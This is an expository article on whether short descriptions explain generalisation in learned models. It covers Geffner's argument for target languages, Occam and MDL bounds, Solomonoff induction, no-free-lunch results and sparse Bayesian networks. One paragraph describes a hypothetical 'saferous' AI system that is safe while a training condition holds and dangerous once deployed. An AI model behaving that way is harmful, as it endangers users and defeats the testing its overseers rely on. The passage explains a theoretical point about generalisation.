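# Compact descriptions as an inductive bias in learned models

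## The claim and the ideas it rests on

In machine learning, a compact description is a model that takes few symbols to write down compared with the data it accounts for. Many models fit any finite set of observations, so a learning program needs a criterion besides fit to choose among them, and brevity is one of the oldest. Hector Geffner, who works on automated planning (the branch of AI that looks for sequences of actions to reach a goal), argued in 2021 that learned models generalise mostly because they are short descriptions in a suitable formal language. He added that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, has no similar notion.

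A small example shows the appeal of compact descriptions. An agent moves along a corridor of three cells that holds two packages. It can step to a neighbouring cell, pick up a package, or drop the one it carries. Bonet and Geffner (2022), in *Language-Based Causal Representation Learning*, count 45 possible states and 96 steps from one state to another. One model of this world is a table of 96 lines, each giving a numbered state, an action and the state that follows. Another model consists of three rules, one per action. The rule for picking up is roughly that if the agent and package p are both in cell x and the agent's hands are empty, then afterwards the agent holds p and p is no longer in x.

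Both models reproduce all 96 steps without error. Adding a fourth cell or a third package creates new states that the table doesn't cover. The three rules still apply unchanged, once someone lists the new objects and which cells are adjacent.

### Terms

Generalisation is correct prediction on cases that were not in the training data. If a learner sees 80 of the 96 steps and predicts the other 16 correctly, it has generalised. Structural generalisation is generalisation to cases of a new kind, such as the corridor with a third package. The two need separate treatment because standard learning theory assumes that test cases come from the same distribution as the training cases. Goyal and Bengio (2020) note in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* that without this assumption the theory gives no guarantee, and new assumptions are needed to connect the old cases with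 the new ones.

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner choose one hypothesis over others that fit the data equally well. Gordon and desJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, give an example with blocks on a table. A small blue cube stays put and a small red sphere rolls off. "Small blue blocks are stable" fits both observations, and so does "cubes are stable". The first hypothesis implies that a small blue sphere would be stable, but the second doesn't. The data fit both, so the learner's choice between them depends on its bias.

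That bias can take two forms. A learner whose vocabulary contains only shapes has a restriction bias, because it cannot express the hypothesis about colour. A learner that can use size, colour and shape but tries size and colour first has a preference bias (in this instance a bad one). Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, draws the same contrast with curve fitting. One can exclude every polynomial above a quadratic, or allow terms of very high order and penalize each coefficient more heavily the higher its order. The second approach fits a straight line to points that lie along one, and bends the curve only where the data require it. Wilson thinks restriction is unnecessary and arguably harmful, since it rules out hypotheses that might be true.

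A target language is a formal language with a fixed meaning, chosen in advance, in which the learned model must be written. The corridor rules are in STRIPS, a planning language from the early 1970s. Its meaning is fixed in the sense that the rules, a list of objects and a starting state determine exactly one graph of states and steps. Anyone can therefore work out what the model predicts without knowing how the learner found it.

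Description length is the number of bits, or another stated count of symbols, needed to write a model in a given language. Copying out a thousand alternating 0s and 1s takes a thousand symbols, but describing them in a language that can express repetition takes only a few. For planning models, Bonet and Geffner count the rules, the predicates (the properties and relations that the rules mention) and the number of arguments each rule and predicate takes. The corridor model has three rules with two arguments each, and five predicates with six arguments in total.

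The words "in a given language" matter because the syntax of the description language determines how succinct a description can be, as *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* observes. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), on a theory of prediction that gives shorter programs more weight, adds that any predictor corresponds to some description-length function, and so has some simplicity bias. The language therefore has to be chosen before anyone knows which model won. Someone who chooses it afterwards can always pick one that gives the winner a short description.

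### Geffner's argument

Geffner (2021) makes the argument in *Target Languages (vs. Inductive Biases) for Learning to Act and Plan*, published in the 2022 AAAI conference proceedings. Deep learning had produced remarkable players of chess, Go and Atari games, but progress on situations unlike those in training had been slow, and researchers expected the right inductive biases to close the gap. Geffner began by objecting that these researchers often used "inductive bias" for an intuition that nobody had spelled out formally or evaluated directly.

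The paper's example is Minigrid, a simulated grid world in which an agent receives instructions such as fetching a box and then opening a door. Neural learners needed millions of trials there and still fell short of complete success. The usual response was to build an assumption into the architecture, such as that objects interact only sparsely, and compare scores. Geffner wanted to establish first what exactly the learner is supposed to learn, and how to characterise it mathematically, apart from the computation that finds it. Geffner proposes choosing a formal language suited to the problem and searching for a model in that language. In an epigraph, Judea Pearl, the founder of the modern theory of causal models, compares the task to searching a haystack, which goes better if one knows "what a needle looks like".

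One paragraph of the paper then ties languages to brevity. It contains four claims.

1. Generalisation is "most often the result of learning compact descriptions".
2. Each language has its own source of compactness. Bayesian networks (graphs of which variables depend directly on which) get theirs from sparse graphs, causal models from the meaning of interventions, and planning models from action schemas, which are rules with variables like the three above.
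3. Representation size is therefore a key bias in language-based learning.
4. Deep learning has no similar notion.

Geffner's claim about size allows exceptions ("most often") and covers only learning over formal languages. The language itself is also a bias, because it excludes many possible models. Elsewhere in the paper, Geffner stresses that a handful of small integers, such as the number of schemas and predicates, characterises the whole space of possible planning models. The proposal therefore combines a restriction bias (the language) with a preference bias (the size), and it is an open question which has the larger effect.

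The paper makes its remark about deep learning in half a sentence and offers no argument for it. In the other half, it proposes that the right biases for neural networks would be those that deliver "compact and reusable representations of this type".

### Top-down and bottom-up

Geffner (2023), in the slides *Learning general policies and sketches*, distinguishes top-down from bottom-up learning. In top-down learning, the learner looks for a representation in a language with a suitable syntax and meaning. In bottom-up learning, useful representations emerge from the data, the architecture, the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) and the "right" bias.

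Geffner was answering the bottom-up view of Goyal and Bengio. They argued that deep learning succeeded partly because its architectures already contain good biases. Convolution, for example, applies the same small filter everywhere in an image, so a network treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears. They held that more data and computing power would not be enough for networks to generalise to new kinds of cases, and proposed further biases: sparse dependencies between variables, and knowledge that a network represents once over abstract variables and then applies to many instances.

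This is close to what Geffner wants. Both sides want pieces of knowledge that a system can recombine, but they disagree about whether someone must fix a formal language for those pieces before training. Fixing the language first, as the top-down side does, makes it possible to explain why a model generalises by pointing to what its rules mean. The bottom-up side can start from raw images in which nobody has identified the objects. Geffner concedes that finding the variables in unstructured data is a key obstacle, though a technical and solvable one. Bonet and Geffner also list continuous and random change among the things that STRIPS leaves out.

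The two approaches can be combined. Geffner's proposal allows a neural network to do the search, and the tutorial *Representation learning to act and plan* (Bonet and Geffner, 2026) includes neural networks that learn STRIPS models. The tutorial calls deep learning "a true revolution" but lists generalisation beyond the training distribution among its limits. Its abstract, *Learning General Representations to Act and Plan* (Geffner and Bonet, 2026), describes deep learning's methodology for sequential decisions as "largely bottom-up and ad hoc". Geffner and Bonet therefore still make the same criticism of its method after five years of progress.

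### Short and reusable

Geffner recommends representations that are both compact and reusable. A model is reusable if its parts apply unchanged in situations other than the ones that produced it. Having one of these properties does not guarantee the other, as the corridor example shows.

Bonet and Geffner report that when the training corridor contains a single package, the most compact model has a predicate meaning "the package is in cell x", with no argument for *which* package. This model accounts for every observation but fails as soon as a second package appears. If the corridor has only two cells, the learner also drops the adjacency relation, because so small a grid can be modeled without describing its layout. The reusable model, with its predicate "package p is in cell x", fits the one-package data just as well but is longer, so a learner that strictly prefers brevity rejects it.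 When the training corridor contains two packages, the learner prefers the reusable model, because one predicate with an extra argument is now the shorter way to keep track of both.

*Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in computer programs. Suppose two programs each contain the same block of ten lines, and turning the block into a function adds one line for the definition and one for each call. Within either program, using the function takes twelve lines instead of ten. When the two programs are joined, it takes thirteen lines instead of twenty. The shortest description has a reusable part only when the data contain more than one use for it.

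A preference for short models can produce reusable parts if the data is varied enough that reusing parts makes the model shorter. With narrow data, it can just as easily produce a short model that is useful only for that data.

### What would count as evidence

The claim that generalisation mostly comes from compact descriptions needs more support than examples of short models that work. The evidence would be stronger if, among models that fit the same data equally well, shorter ones predicted unseen cases more accurately over a wide range of tasks, ideally with an explanation of why they should. Long models that predict equally well count against the claim, and so do short models that fit the data but fail on unseen cases. Geffner says only "most often", so a few counterexamples would weaken the claim much less than a whole class of successful learners with no measurable preference for short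 models. The type of test also matters, because success on withheld steps in the same corridor is very weak evidence of success in a corridor with more packages.

We can largely check the claim about sources of compactness by rewriting the same model without the feature Geffner credits and comparing the lengths of the two descriptions. If the description hardly grows, the compactness comes from something else. The claim seems most doubtful for causal models, because Geffner describes them as a kind of Bayesian network, and some of their brevity may come from the sparse graph.

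Testing whether size is a key bias requires holding the language fixed. The claim would gain support if a learner that minimises size found the general model and a learner that accepts any fitting model in the same language did not. It would be weaker if some method found general models without minimising anything. A possible example is SIFT, a system that Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner (2024) introduced in *Learning Lifted STRIPS Models from Action Traces Alone*. SIFT takes possible predicates one at a time, checks whether each is consistent with the observed sequences of actions, and builds the model from those that pass. Bonet and Geffner's 2026 tutorial mentions no minimisation of size when it describes SIFT, which suggests that the language may account for some of what the 2021 paper attributes to brevity. However, the two learners receive different inputs. SIFT's input names the objects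 that each action involves, whereas the learner in the corridor example gets only a graph whose edges are labelled Move, Pick or Drop.

If the remark about deep learning means that researchers in the field had no concept of compactness, it was doubtful when Geffner wrote it. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) had already compared the number of parameters in a model with the number of input regions it can tell apart. Methods such as clustering need about N parameters to distinguish N regions. Networks that describe each input with a combination of features can distinguish up to about 2<sup>N</sup> regions with a number of parameters proportional to N, because each feature helps describe many regions. Depth adds further ways to reuse features. But this comparison concerns which functions a network can express, and leaves open which of them training will find.

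On the other reading, the remark means that nothing in training itself plays the role that size plays in a search over STRIPS models. Later work disputes this. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) proposes that deep networks are biased toward simple fits and that the bias is stronger in bigger networks, and Wilson argues that neural networks have a soft preference for solutions that compress well. Evidence for this position would have to show that trained networks score lower on a complexity measure fixed beforehand than other networks with the same fit, and that low scores are linked to correct predictions on new cases. Even that evidence would meet only half of Geffner's standard, because a trained network might compress to a very small file and still contain no part that carries over to a third package.

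## Why a short description that fits the data predicts new data

A short description that fits the data can predict new data because there are few short descriptions. When a learner chooses among only a handful of hypotheses, a bad one is unlikely to fit a large data set by luck, so a good fit is strong evidence. With billions of billions to choose from, some bad ones will fit, and a good fit is very weak evidence. Blumer and colleagues proved in *Occam's razor* (1987) that any fast method of finding a nearly shortest hypothesis consistent with the observations is also a fast method of learning to predict new ones.

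### The Occam bound

In the simplest case, each example is an input with its correct yes/no label, and all examples come independently from the same source. A hypothesis is a rule that labels every possible input. Its error is the probability that it mislabels a new example from that source.

The learner must fix a language for hypotheses before seeing the data. The language must be prefix-free, which means that no description is the beginning of a longer one. (Ending every description with a special symbol is enough to ensure this.) *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) uses coin tosses to derive the Kraft inequality for such a language. If we toss a fair coin, write down 0 or 1 each time, and stop as soon as the sequence is a complete description, the chance of stopping at a particular description of L bits is 2<sup>−L</sup>. The inequality states that these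 chances add up to at most 1, which is true because no run can stop at two different descriptions.

The bound now takes four steps.

1. Take one hypothesis with an error of at least ε. It labels a random example correctly with probability at most 1 − ε, and m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>, which is no more than e<sup>−εm</sup>.
2. Choose a total risk δ of being fooled, and give each hypothesis a share of it. A hypothesis of L bits gets δ · 2<sup>−L</sup>. By the Kraft inequality, the shares add up to at most δ.
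3. For each hypothesis, find the error at which the chance of a lucky fit equals its share. Setting e<sup>−εm</sup> = δ · 2<sup>−L</sup> gives ε = (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m.
4. The chance that any hypothesis at all exceeds its own level and still fits the data is at most the sum of the shares, which is at most δ.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis that has an L-bit description and fits all m examples has an error of at most (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m. Because this bound holds for all such hypotheses at once, the learner can look at the data before choosing one, but the description language must be fixed beforehand.

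With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the bound is as follows. The last column is slightly more precise because it uses (1 − ε)<sup>m</sup> in step 1 instead of the exponential.

| Length of the hypothesis | Bound on its error | More precise bound |
|---|---|---|
| 200 bits | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 2,000 bits | 14% | 13% |
| 10,000 bits | 69% | 50% |
| 20,000 bits | 139% | 75% |

At 20,000 bits there is no useful guarantee, since even the more precise figure is worse than tossing a coin. A 10,000-bit hypothesis could be a list of the 10,000 labels, and its guarantee is no better than chance. The guarantee is useful only when the hypothesis takes fewer bits than the labels it accounts for. Requiring more confidence has little effect by comparison, since cutting δ from one in a hundred to one in a million adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the error bound.

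The bound gives reason to expect that a short hypothesis that fits the data will predict well, but it does not imply that a long one will predict badly. A 20,000-bit hypothesis may predict perfectly, but its fit to 10,000 examples gives no reason to expect that.

Board and Pitt proved a partial converse in 1990, and *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail, 2023) strengthened it. The converse applies to classes of hypotheses that allow a list of exceptions to be attached to any member. If some efficient method can reliably learn such a class from independent examples, then a method that finds short hypotheses can learn it too. This doesn't imply that every successful learner finds short hypotheses.

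### When no short hypothesis fits perfectly

Real data contain mistakes. Suppose someone flips a tenth of the 10,000 labels at random. A hypothesis that fits every label must record which ones changed, and that takes about 4,700 bits on average. The best guarantee is then an error rate of at most about 33%, whereas a rule that ignored the flips would be wrong only 10% of the time.

*Understanding Machine Learning* gives a version of the bound that allows training errors. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error on new examples exceeds the error on the training examples by at most √((L + ln(2/δ))/2m). In the example above, this limit is 10 percentage points at 200 bits and 32 at 2,000 bits. This guarantee is weaker, and halving the gap requires four times as many examples.

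Minimum description length (MDL) measures both sides of the same trade-off in bits. A two-part code describes a model and then describes the data with the model's help, and MDL chooses the model that gives the shortest total description. Sending the 10,000 labels directly to someone who already has the inputs takes 10,000 bits. Rule A takes 200 bits to describe and gets 100 labels wrong. Identifying those 100 takes about 800 more bits, for a total of a little over 1,000. Rule B takes 900 bits and makes no mistakes, so MDL chooses B.

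*Understanding Machine Learning* uses the name MDL for a different rule, which minimises the bound with the square root. That rule chooses A, with a guarantee of 11% against 21% for B. Since B makes no training errors, the first bound also applies to it and gives about 6%. Zhu and Srebro distinguish the two rules in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification* (2025), calling the second structural risk minimisation and noting that it balances fit against length differently. So even in a fixed language, "prefer short descriptions" doesn't specify how many bits a training error is worth.

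### Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff's prior

The bound works for any language, so the language can be very expressive. *Understanding Machine Learning* suggests writing hypotheses as C++ programs and measuring each by its size after compression with gzip. The theoretical limit of this idea is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object or computes a function on a fixed universal computer. No program can calculate it in general, because that would require knowing which programs ever finish. Practical compressors give only upper limits on it.

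The invariance theorem limits how much Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of universal computer. Any universal computer can run another's programs through an interpreter, so switching computers changes all lengths by at most the length of an interpreter. As *Solomonoff induction* explains, the difference per symbol becomes negligible if we fix two computers and then consider longer and longer sequences, but if we fix the sequence first, we can choose two computers that make the difference as large as we like. In the case with 10,000 examples, a 5,000-bit interpreter would add 35 percentage points to the bound.

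In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed predicting with all programs instead of choosing the shortest. Each program assigns probabilities to the next bit of a sequence, and a program of L bits starts with a weight of about 2<sup>−L</sup>. The combined prediction is the weighted average, and the weights rise for programs that have predicted well so far. Using all programs is closely related to using the shortest one. *The Coding Theorem* is named after the result that a random program outputs a given finite string with probability 2<sup>−K</sup>, up to a constant factor, where K is the string's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it.

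We measure a predictor's loss on a sequence as minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave that sequence. This mixture gives every sequence at least 2<sup>−L</sup> times the probability that an L-bit program gives it, so its loss is at most L bits higher than the program's. If some 200-bit program predicts a sequence well, the mixture's total loss is at most 200 bits higher, even over a billion steps. This bound holds even if the examples aren't independent.

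In the Occam bound, 2<sup>−L</sup> is a hypothesis's share of the allowed failure probability, and in Solomonoff's mixture it is a prior probability. In a two-part code, its negative base-2 logarithm, L, is the length of the first part in bits.

Solomonoff's predictor cannot run on a real computer, and an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that no computable substitute can do everything it does. For any computable predictor, there is a program that generates a sequence the predictor never learns. At each step, the program calculates the predictor's probabilities for the next bit and outputs a bit to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. Solomonoff's predictor would eventually predict this sequence correctly, because its mixture gives some weight to the program that generates it.

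### Only new cases from the same source

Step 1 of the Occam bound multiplies the chances of success on separate examples and then applies the result to the next example. Both operations require all examples, old and new, to be drawn independently from the same source. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, note that the original theorems also assume noise-free labels.

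If the shortest model of the one-package corridor fits enough random steps, the bound correctly guarantees a low error on further steps in one-package corridors. But the bound does not cover corridors with two packages, where the model fails.

Structural generalisation requires a language whose meaning extends to the new cases. The language of the STRIPS rules does this, but that of the 96-line table doesn't. The meaning of the language determines what the model predicts, not whether the prediction is correct. If someone adds a third package but glues it to the floor, the rule for picking up wrongly predicts that the package can be lifted, however short the rule is and however well it fitted the earlier data.

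In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give an example from AI safety. Suppose a condition E holds throughout a system's training but stops holding once people use the system. Define "saferous" to mean safe while E holds and dangerous otherwise. Every training example of a safe response is also an example of a saferous response, so the data fit both descriptions equally well. "Safe" is the shorter description in English, but "saferous" would be shorter in a language that had a basic word for it and none for "safe".

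Solomonoff's guarantee doesn't assume a fixed source, but it doesn't solve this problem, because it only limits how much worse the mixture predicts than its competitors. If the world changes in a way that no short program predicts, the mixture and its competitors can all make bad predictions.

### Whether simplicity matters at all

The proof of the Occam bound relies only on short hypotheses being scarce, not on their being simple. The statistician Cosma Shalizi makes this objection in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), with a deliberately absurd example. He numbers all possible rules in some order and keeps only those whose number is p to the power p<sup>p</sup>, where p is a prime no larger than the number of examples.

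With 10,000 examples, Shalizi's recipe keeps 1,229 rules. If one of them fits all the examples, its error is at most 0.12% with 99% confidence, a far better guarantee than the one for the 200-bit hypothesis. Yet the rules are so long that, for the largest prime, the program's length in bits is a number with almost 40,000 digits.

This doesn't contradict the Occam bound. One could define a language that describes only these 1,229 rules, and each would be short in it, needing no more than 11 bits. Calling a rule short in a language fixed in advance therefore means little more than that the rule is on a short list drawn up in advance.

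Ebtekar and colleagues give a more general version of the point. They start with any class of yes/no rules and any function, however irregular, that marks some inputs. Reversing every rule's answer on the marked inputs produces a new class that can fit exactly as many labellings as the old one. Classical learning theory therefore treats the two classes alike, although every rule in the new class may look very complicated.

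The objection goes back to at least 1978, when Judea Pearl remarked that the simplicity of the individual hypotheses is "only incidental" to such arguments (quoted in Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, 2026). The 2026 paper also cites Pedro Domingos (1999) and Herrmann (2020) for the point that length depends on the encoding. Counting parameters does not solve the problem. The curves sin(αx) have a single parameter, but with a suitable α, written to enough decimal places, one can reproduce any labelling of any number of suitably chosen points.

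*Solomonoff induction* argues that the guarantee for Solomonoff's mixture comes from giving every predictor some positive weight, and that the mixture's association with brevity has no clear role in the guarantee. Other positive weights also give a guarantee, with different constants.

Geffner's claim still holds in a weaker form despite this objection. Geffner wants researchers to choose the target language before learning starts, as the bound requires, so the guarantee applies to a short STRIPS model that fits enough data. But finding such a model depends largely on the choice of language, because a bad language would have no short model that fits.

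### No bias suits every problem

The no-free-lunch theorems imply that no single language is right for all problems. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate the theorems with a small example. An unknown function takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a whole number in the same range. The learner sees that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and must predict f(0). About 288 quintillion functions agree with these observations. Each of the 19 possible values of f(0) is correct for exactly one nineteenth of them, so no method of prediction beats guessing when averaged over all these functions.

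The function most people would guess, f(x) = x, and the function f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), calculated modulo 19 (keeping only the remainder after division by 19), fit the data equally well, but the first gives f(0) = 0 and the second gives f(0) = 9. The first belongs to the class of 361 functions of the form ax + b, and the second belongs to an equally small class, the functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. This undermines the standard reply that the first is better supported because it comes from a small class, whereas the second is one of 130,321 cubics. A learner restricted to either class of 361 is equally safe from fitting the data by luck. Counting the functions in each class cannot show which class contains a good approximation to the true function.

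The usual textbook theorem, as given in *Statistical Learning Theory*, covers any learner trained on fewer than half of the possible inputs. For every such learner, there is a problem that some rule solves perfectly but on which the learner has at least a one in seven chance of an error rate of 1/8 or more.

Shalev-Shwartz raises this apparent conflict with the Occam bound in *Introduction to Machine Learning*, asking how MDL can learn any Python program if no learner can learn everything. MDL can do this because the number of examples it needs depends on the program. The shortest program that fits is never longer than the correct one, so the bound for the correct one applies. To guarantee at most 1% error with 99% confidence, the learner needs about 56,000 examples if the correct program takes 800 bits, and about 555,000 if it takes 8,000. For any given number of examples, some programs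 are too long for this guarantee.

Almost all possible lists of 10,000 binary labels have no short description. A prefix-free language has at most 2<sup>2,000</sup> descriptions of 2,000 bits or fewer, so these descriptions can fit at most one in 2<sup>8,000</sup> of the lists. The bound is useful only because the data people care about often belong to that tiny minority.

A learner cannot learn from experience alone which bias to use. Ebtekar and colleagues show this by applying the same counting argument to a series of problems. Even if a learner has solved every earlier problem completely, the next could be any function, and without a prior preference all functions are equally likely. They extend the point to evolution, where selection also needs an initial bias to work. In their toy population, each creature computes some function and survives a day only if it returns the number it received.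 After tests on 4, 8 and 11, every survivor gets those three right. But if the original population contained all functions in equal numbers, survivors do no better than chance on the fourth day.

### Simple classes and simple models

Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss these points in relation to neural networks. Large networks can fit their training data perfectly, even when the labels are random, so the class of functions they can learn is not small. Yet the same networks generalise well on real data. Many researchers, including Wilson, explain this by saying that training is biased towards simple functions among those that fit.

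Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this changes the meaning of simplicity. A classical theorem shows that if a *class* of models has low capacity, meaning that it cannot fit arbitrary labels, then training error is a good guide to error on new data for every model in the class. The newer explanations refer to a property of an *individual* model, such as smoothness, a small weight norm or low Kolmogorov complexity. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that ties any such property to generalisation. They argue that calling the property "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption look like an application of Occam's razor.

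The Occam bound gives each hypothesis its own guarantee. *Understanding Machine Learning* derives its version by treating every hypothesis as a class with one member and giving each class a weight. The weight comes from the code, so the same hypothesis gets a different guarantee under a different code. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe a theorem of this kind in Wilson's paper as essentially structural risk minimisation, which belongs to the classical theory.

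A footnote in their paper discusses two more candidates. Some bounds use a trained network's weight norm to define a class of networks, then prove something about that class. PAC-Bayes compression bounds are harder to dismiss. They extend the Occam bound by replacing 2<sup>−L</sup> with any probability distribution fixed before training, and they have given informative guarantees for real networks. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that these bounds apply to individual models, but reply that they are tight only if the models that fit the data are compressible under the chosen distribution, so the link to generalisation depends on an assumption about the learning problem.

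This reply is convincing about explanations but less so about guarantees. Once a learner has found a 200-bit hypothesis that fits 10,000 independent examples, the 1.4% bound applies without any assumption that the world is simple. One can check whether a short hypothesis fits a given data set, but the bound cannot explain why short hypotheses fit so many real data sets. Sterkenburg and colleagues acknowledge that classical theory has the same limitation, since low capacity cannot ensure that a class contains a good model. The gap they identify is much wider for smoothness or weight norm, which come with no code fixed in advance.

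### Short relative to what the learner can already reach

Ebtekar and colleagues agree that length is relative, and propose measuring the length of a description given all the information the learner can already reach, which they call its information vantage point. In their example, the full text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone with a decompression program needs only a compressed file, someone with internet access needs only a one-line download command, and someone who knows the play by heart needs only three words to identify it.

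The learner modulo 19 can break the tie between the two functions by comparing how many observations it takes to select each one. A short program can settle on f(x) = x after seeing only f(4) = 4. No available method would have picked the cubic before seeing all three observations, because its formula contains the numbers 4, 8 and 11.

Ebtekar and colleagues give Solomonoff's predictor access to a string q that contains everything available from the learner's vantage point, such as a snapshot of the web. The programs in the predictor's mixture can look things up in q. If the learner has a more convenient programming language, q contains its interpreter, and a program can use that language by including a short pointer to the interpreter. The choice of universal computer then matters much less.

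The main theorem limits how much this predictor's loss can exceed that of any rival program p on any data x. The excess is at most the number of bits by which access to p shortens the description of x for someone who already has q, plus a small constant.

1. A universal predictor with access to p can run p, so it gives x at least a fixed fraction of the probability that p gives it.
2. Access to q as well as p lowers that probability by at most another constant factor.
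3. The predictor with both p and q can therefore be worse than the rival by no more than a constant. The difference between having both strings and having only q is, by definition, the information that p adds about x.

The older guarantee allowed the mixture to fall behind a rival program by up to the program's full length, while the new one counts only the part of the program that is relevant to the data. If a rival contains a million random bits that have nothing to do with x, the older bound permits a deficit of about a million bits, and the new one permits almost none. A rival that contains next year's sports results can still beat the mixture by a wide margin when those results are the data to be predicted.

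A second theorem shows that, on average, a program of r bits with access to q and a source of random bits cannot produce such a rival with more than about r bits of new information about the data. Ebtekar and colleagues also assume that all physical processes, including engineers' thinking, are computable, and conclude that nobody at the vantage point could design a predictor that does much better.

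The predictor is not computable, and the theorem applies only to the logarithmic loss used above, which rewards hedging. The theorem is false for a simple count of mistakes, because Putnam's construction yields a sequence on which the predictor gets every bit wrong, while either always answering 0 or always answering 1 would be right at least half the time. The theorem also leaves open how well real systems approximate the ideal. *Solomonoff induction* had already noted that any computable method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's for some choice of computer and time limit. Fixing q reduces this freedom, but a claim about how well a real network approximates the ideal would still need a measurement.

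### What one still has to assume about the world

The two 2026 papers are more compatible than their titles suggest. Sterkenburg and colleagues make a strong case that brevity, considered apart from a language fixed in advance, has no proven link to prediction. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that a learner favouring descriptions that are short from its own vantage point will not do much worse, in logarithmic loss, than any accessible method. They acknowledge that this does not prove the learner will predict well. If the data have no pattern that can be found from that vantage point, every accessible method will fail.

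A learner can achieve low error, rather than just low regret, only if the data have a description that is short given what is available to the learner beforehand. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss several reasons why the data might have such a description. One is that the world itself is simple, but they find this too general to explain much. Another is that people may create some of the regularity when they select and organise data. The assumption may also hold only in particular domains. They cite work by Damien Teney and colleagues in which the simplicity bias of a common type of network suits images but not tables of data.

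Geffner's proposal is closest to the last of these. A planning language contains the assumption that the world consists of objects and that an action has the same effects on all objects of the same kind. This is true in the corridor, so three rules replace 96 lines. If each package behaved differently, with one sticking to the floor in cell 2 and another slipping from the agent's hands in cell 3, the rules would need an exception for almost every step, and the STRIPS description would be hardly any shorter than the table.

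## How sparse graphs shorten a probability model

A STRIPS model is short when an action has the same effects on all objects of a kind, while a Bayesian network is short when each variable depends directly on only a few others. The network describes a joint distribution, which gives a probability to every combination of the variables' values. It consists of a table for each variable and a directed graph without cycles, in which each node is a variable. The parents of a variable X are the variables with an edge pointing to X, and X's table gives the probability of each value of X for every combination of its parents' values.

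### One table per variable

By the rules of probability alone, any joint distribution over four variables A, B, C and D is a product of four factors:

P(A, B, C, D) = P(A) · P(B|A) · P(C|A, B) · P(D|A, B, C)

If the variables are binary, the last factor needs eight numbers, one for each combination of values of A, B and C. *The Frugal Inference of Causal Relations* (Forster, Raskutti and colleagues, 2018) discusses a graph in which B is the only parent of D, so the last factor shrinks to P(D|B), which needs two numbers. The missing edges from A and C to D mean that once we know B, knowing A and C doesn't help us predict D. An edge allows a dependence but doesn't require one, so a complete graph, with an edge between every pair of variables, is compatible with any distribution and doesn't reduce how many numbers we need.

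Ten binary variables have 1,024 combinations of values. A full table needs 1,023 numbers, because the probabilities add up to 1 and the last one follows from the rest. If each variable has at most two parents in the graph, the model needs at most 35 numbers. Since the graph has no cycles, we can list the variables so that parents come before their children. The first variable has no parents and needs one number, the second needs at most two, and each of the other eight needs at most four. For twenty variables, the limit is 75, while the full table needs more than a million.

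Wai-yin Lam (2023), in *Causal Razors*, gives the general formula. If variable i has r<sub>i</sub> possible values, the number of parameters in graph G is

|G| = Σ<sub>i</sub> (r<sub>i</sub> − 1) · (product of r<sub>j</sub> over all parents j of i)

The product counts the rows in the variable's table, and each row has r<sub>i</sub> − 1 free numbers.

A standard test case is ALARM, a 1989 network that generates alarm messages for patient monitoring. The *Bayesian Network Repository* of the software package bnlearn lists it with 37 variables, 46 edges and 509 parameters. According to bnlearn's *ALARM monitoring system (synthetic) data set*, each variable has two to four values, so a full probability table would have about 17 quadrillion cells. A complete graph could represent the same distribution, but the description would be about 34 trillion times longer.

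But the number of edges is only a rough guide to a model's size. Another network in the repository, BARLEY, has 48 variables and 84 edges but needs 114,005 parameters. Each parent multiplies the size of its child's table by the number of values the parent can take, so a few variables with many values or many parents can account for most of the total.

### What an extra edge costs

A learner that scores graphs only by fit will not choose a sparse one. Adding a parent never worsens the best fit to the training data, and because of sampling noise it nearly always improves it slightly. Friedman and Yakhini (2013), in *On the Sample Complexity of Learning Bayesian Networks*, point out that scoring by fit alone favours complete graphs, whose many parameters are unreliable when the sample is small.

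Wai Lam and Fahiem Bacchus addressed this problem in 1994 with a method based on minimum description length, the first of its kind according to *Learning the Finer Things* (2023). In its standard form, the learner chooses the graph that minimises

−log<sub>2</sub> P(data | G) + ½ · |G| · log<sub>2</sub> N

where N is the number of examples and the tables contain the frequencies observed in the data. The first term is the length of the data encoded with the model's help, and the second is the length of the parameters. Listing the edges takes at most n² bits for n variables, which is negligible in a large sample. Apart from sign and scale, this is also the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) used in statistics.

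Friedman and Yakhini explain why each parameter is encoded with ½ log<sub>2</sub> N bits. A frequency observed in N examples is a fraction with denominator N, so writing it exactly takes about log<sub>2</sub> N bits. But its sampling error is around 1/√N, so the second half of those bits is mostly noise.

Suppose two binary variables each take both values equally often and agree in 56% of cases. An edge between them adds one parameter and, if the sample shows exactly these frequencies, saves about 0.0104 bits per example.

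| Examples | Bits saved by the edge | Bits for the extra parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| 400 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 10.4 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 104 | 6.6 |

The edge starts to shorten the total description at about 420 examples. With fewer, the learner leaves it out even though the dependence is real. The number of bits an edge adds to the model also depends on how many parents the child already has. If it has three binary parents, a fourth adds eight parameters, and an edge that saves the same 0.0104 bits per example shortens the total description only after about 4,700 examples.

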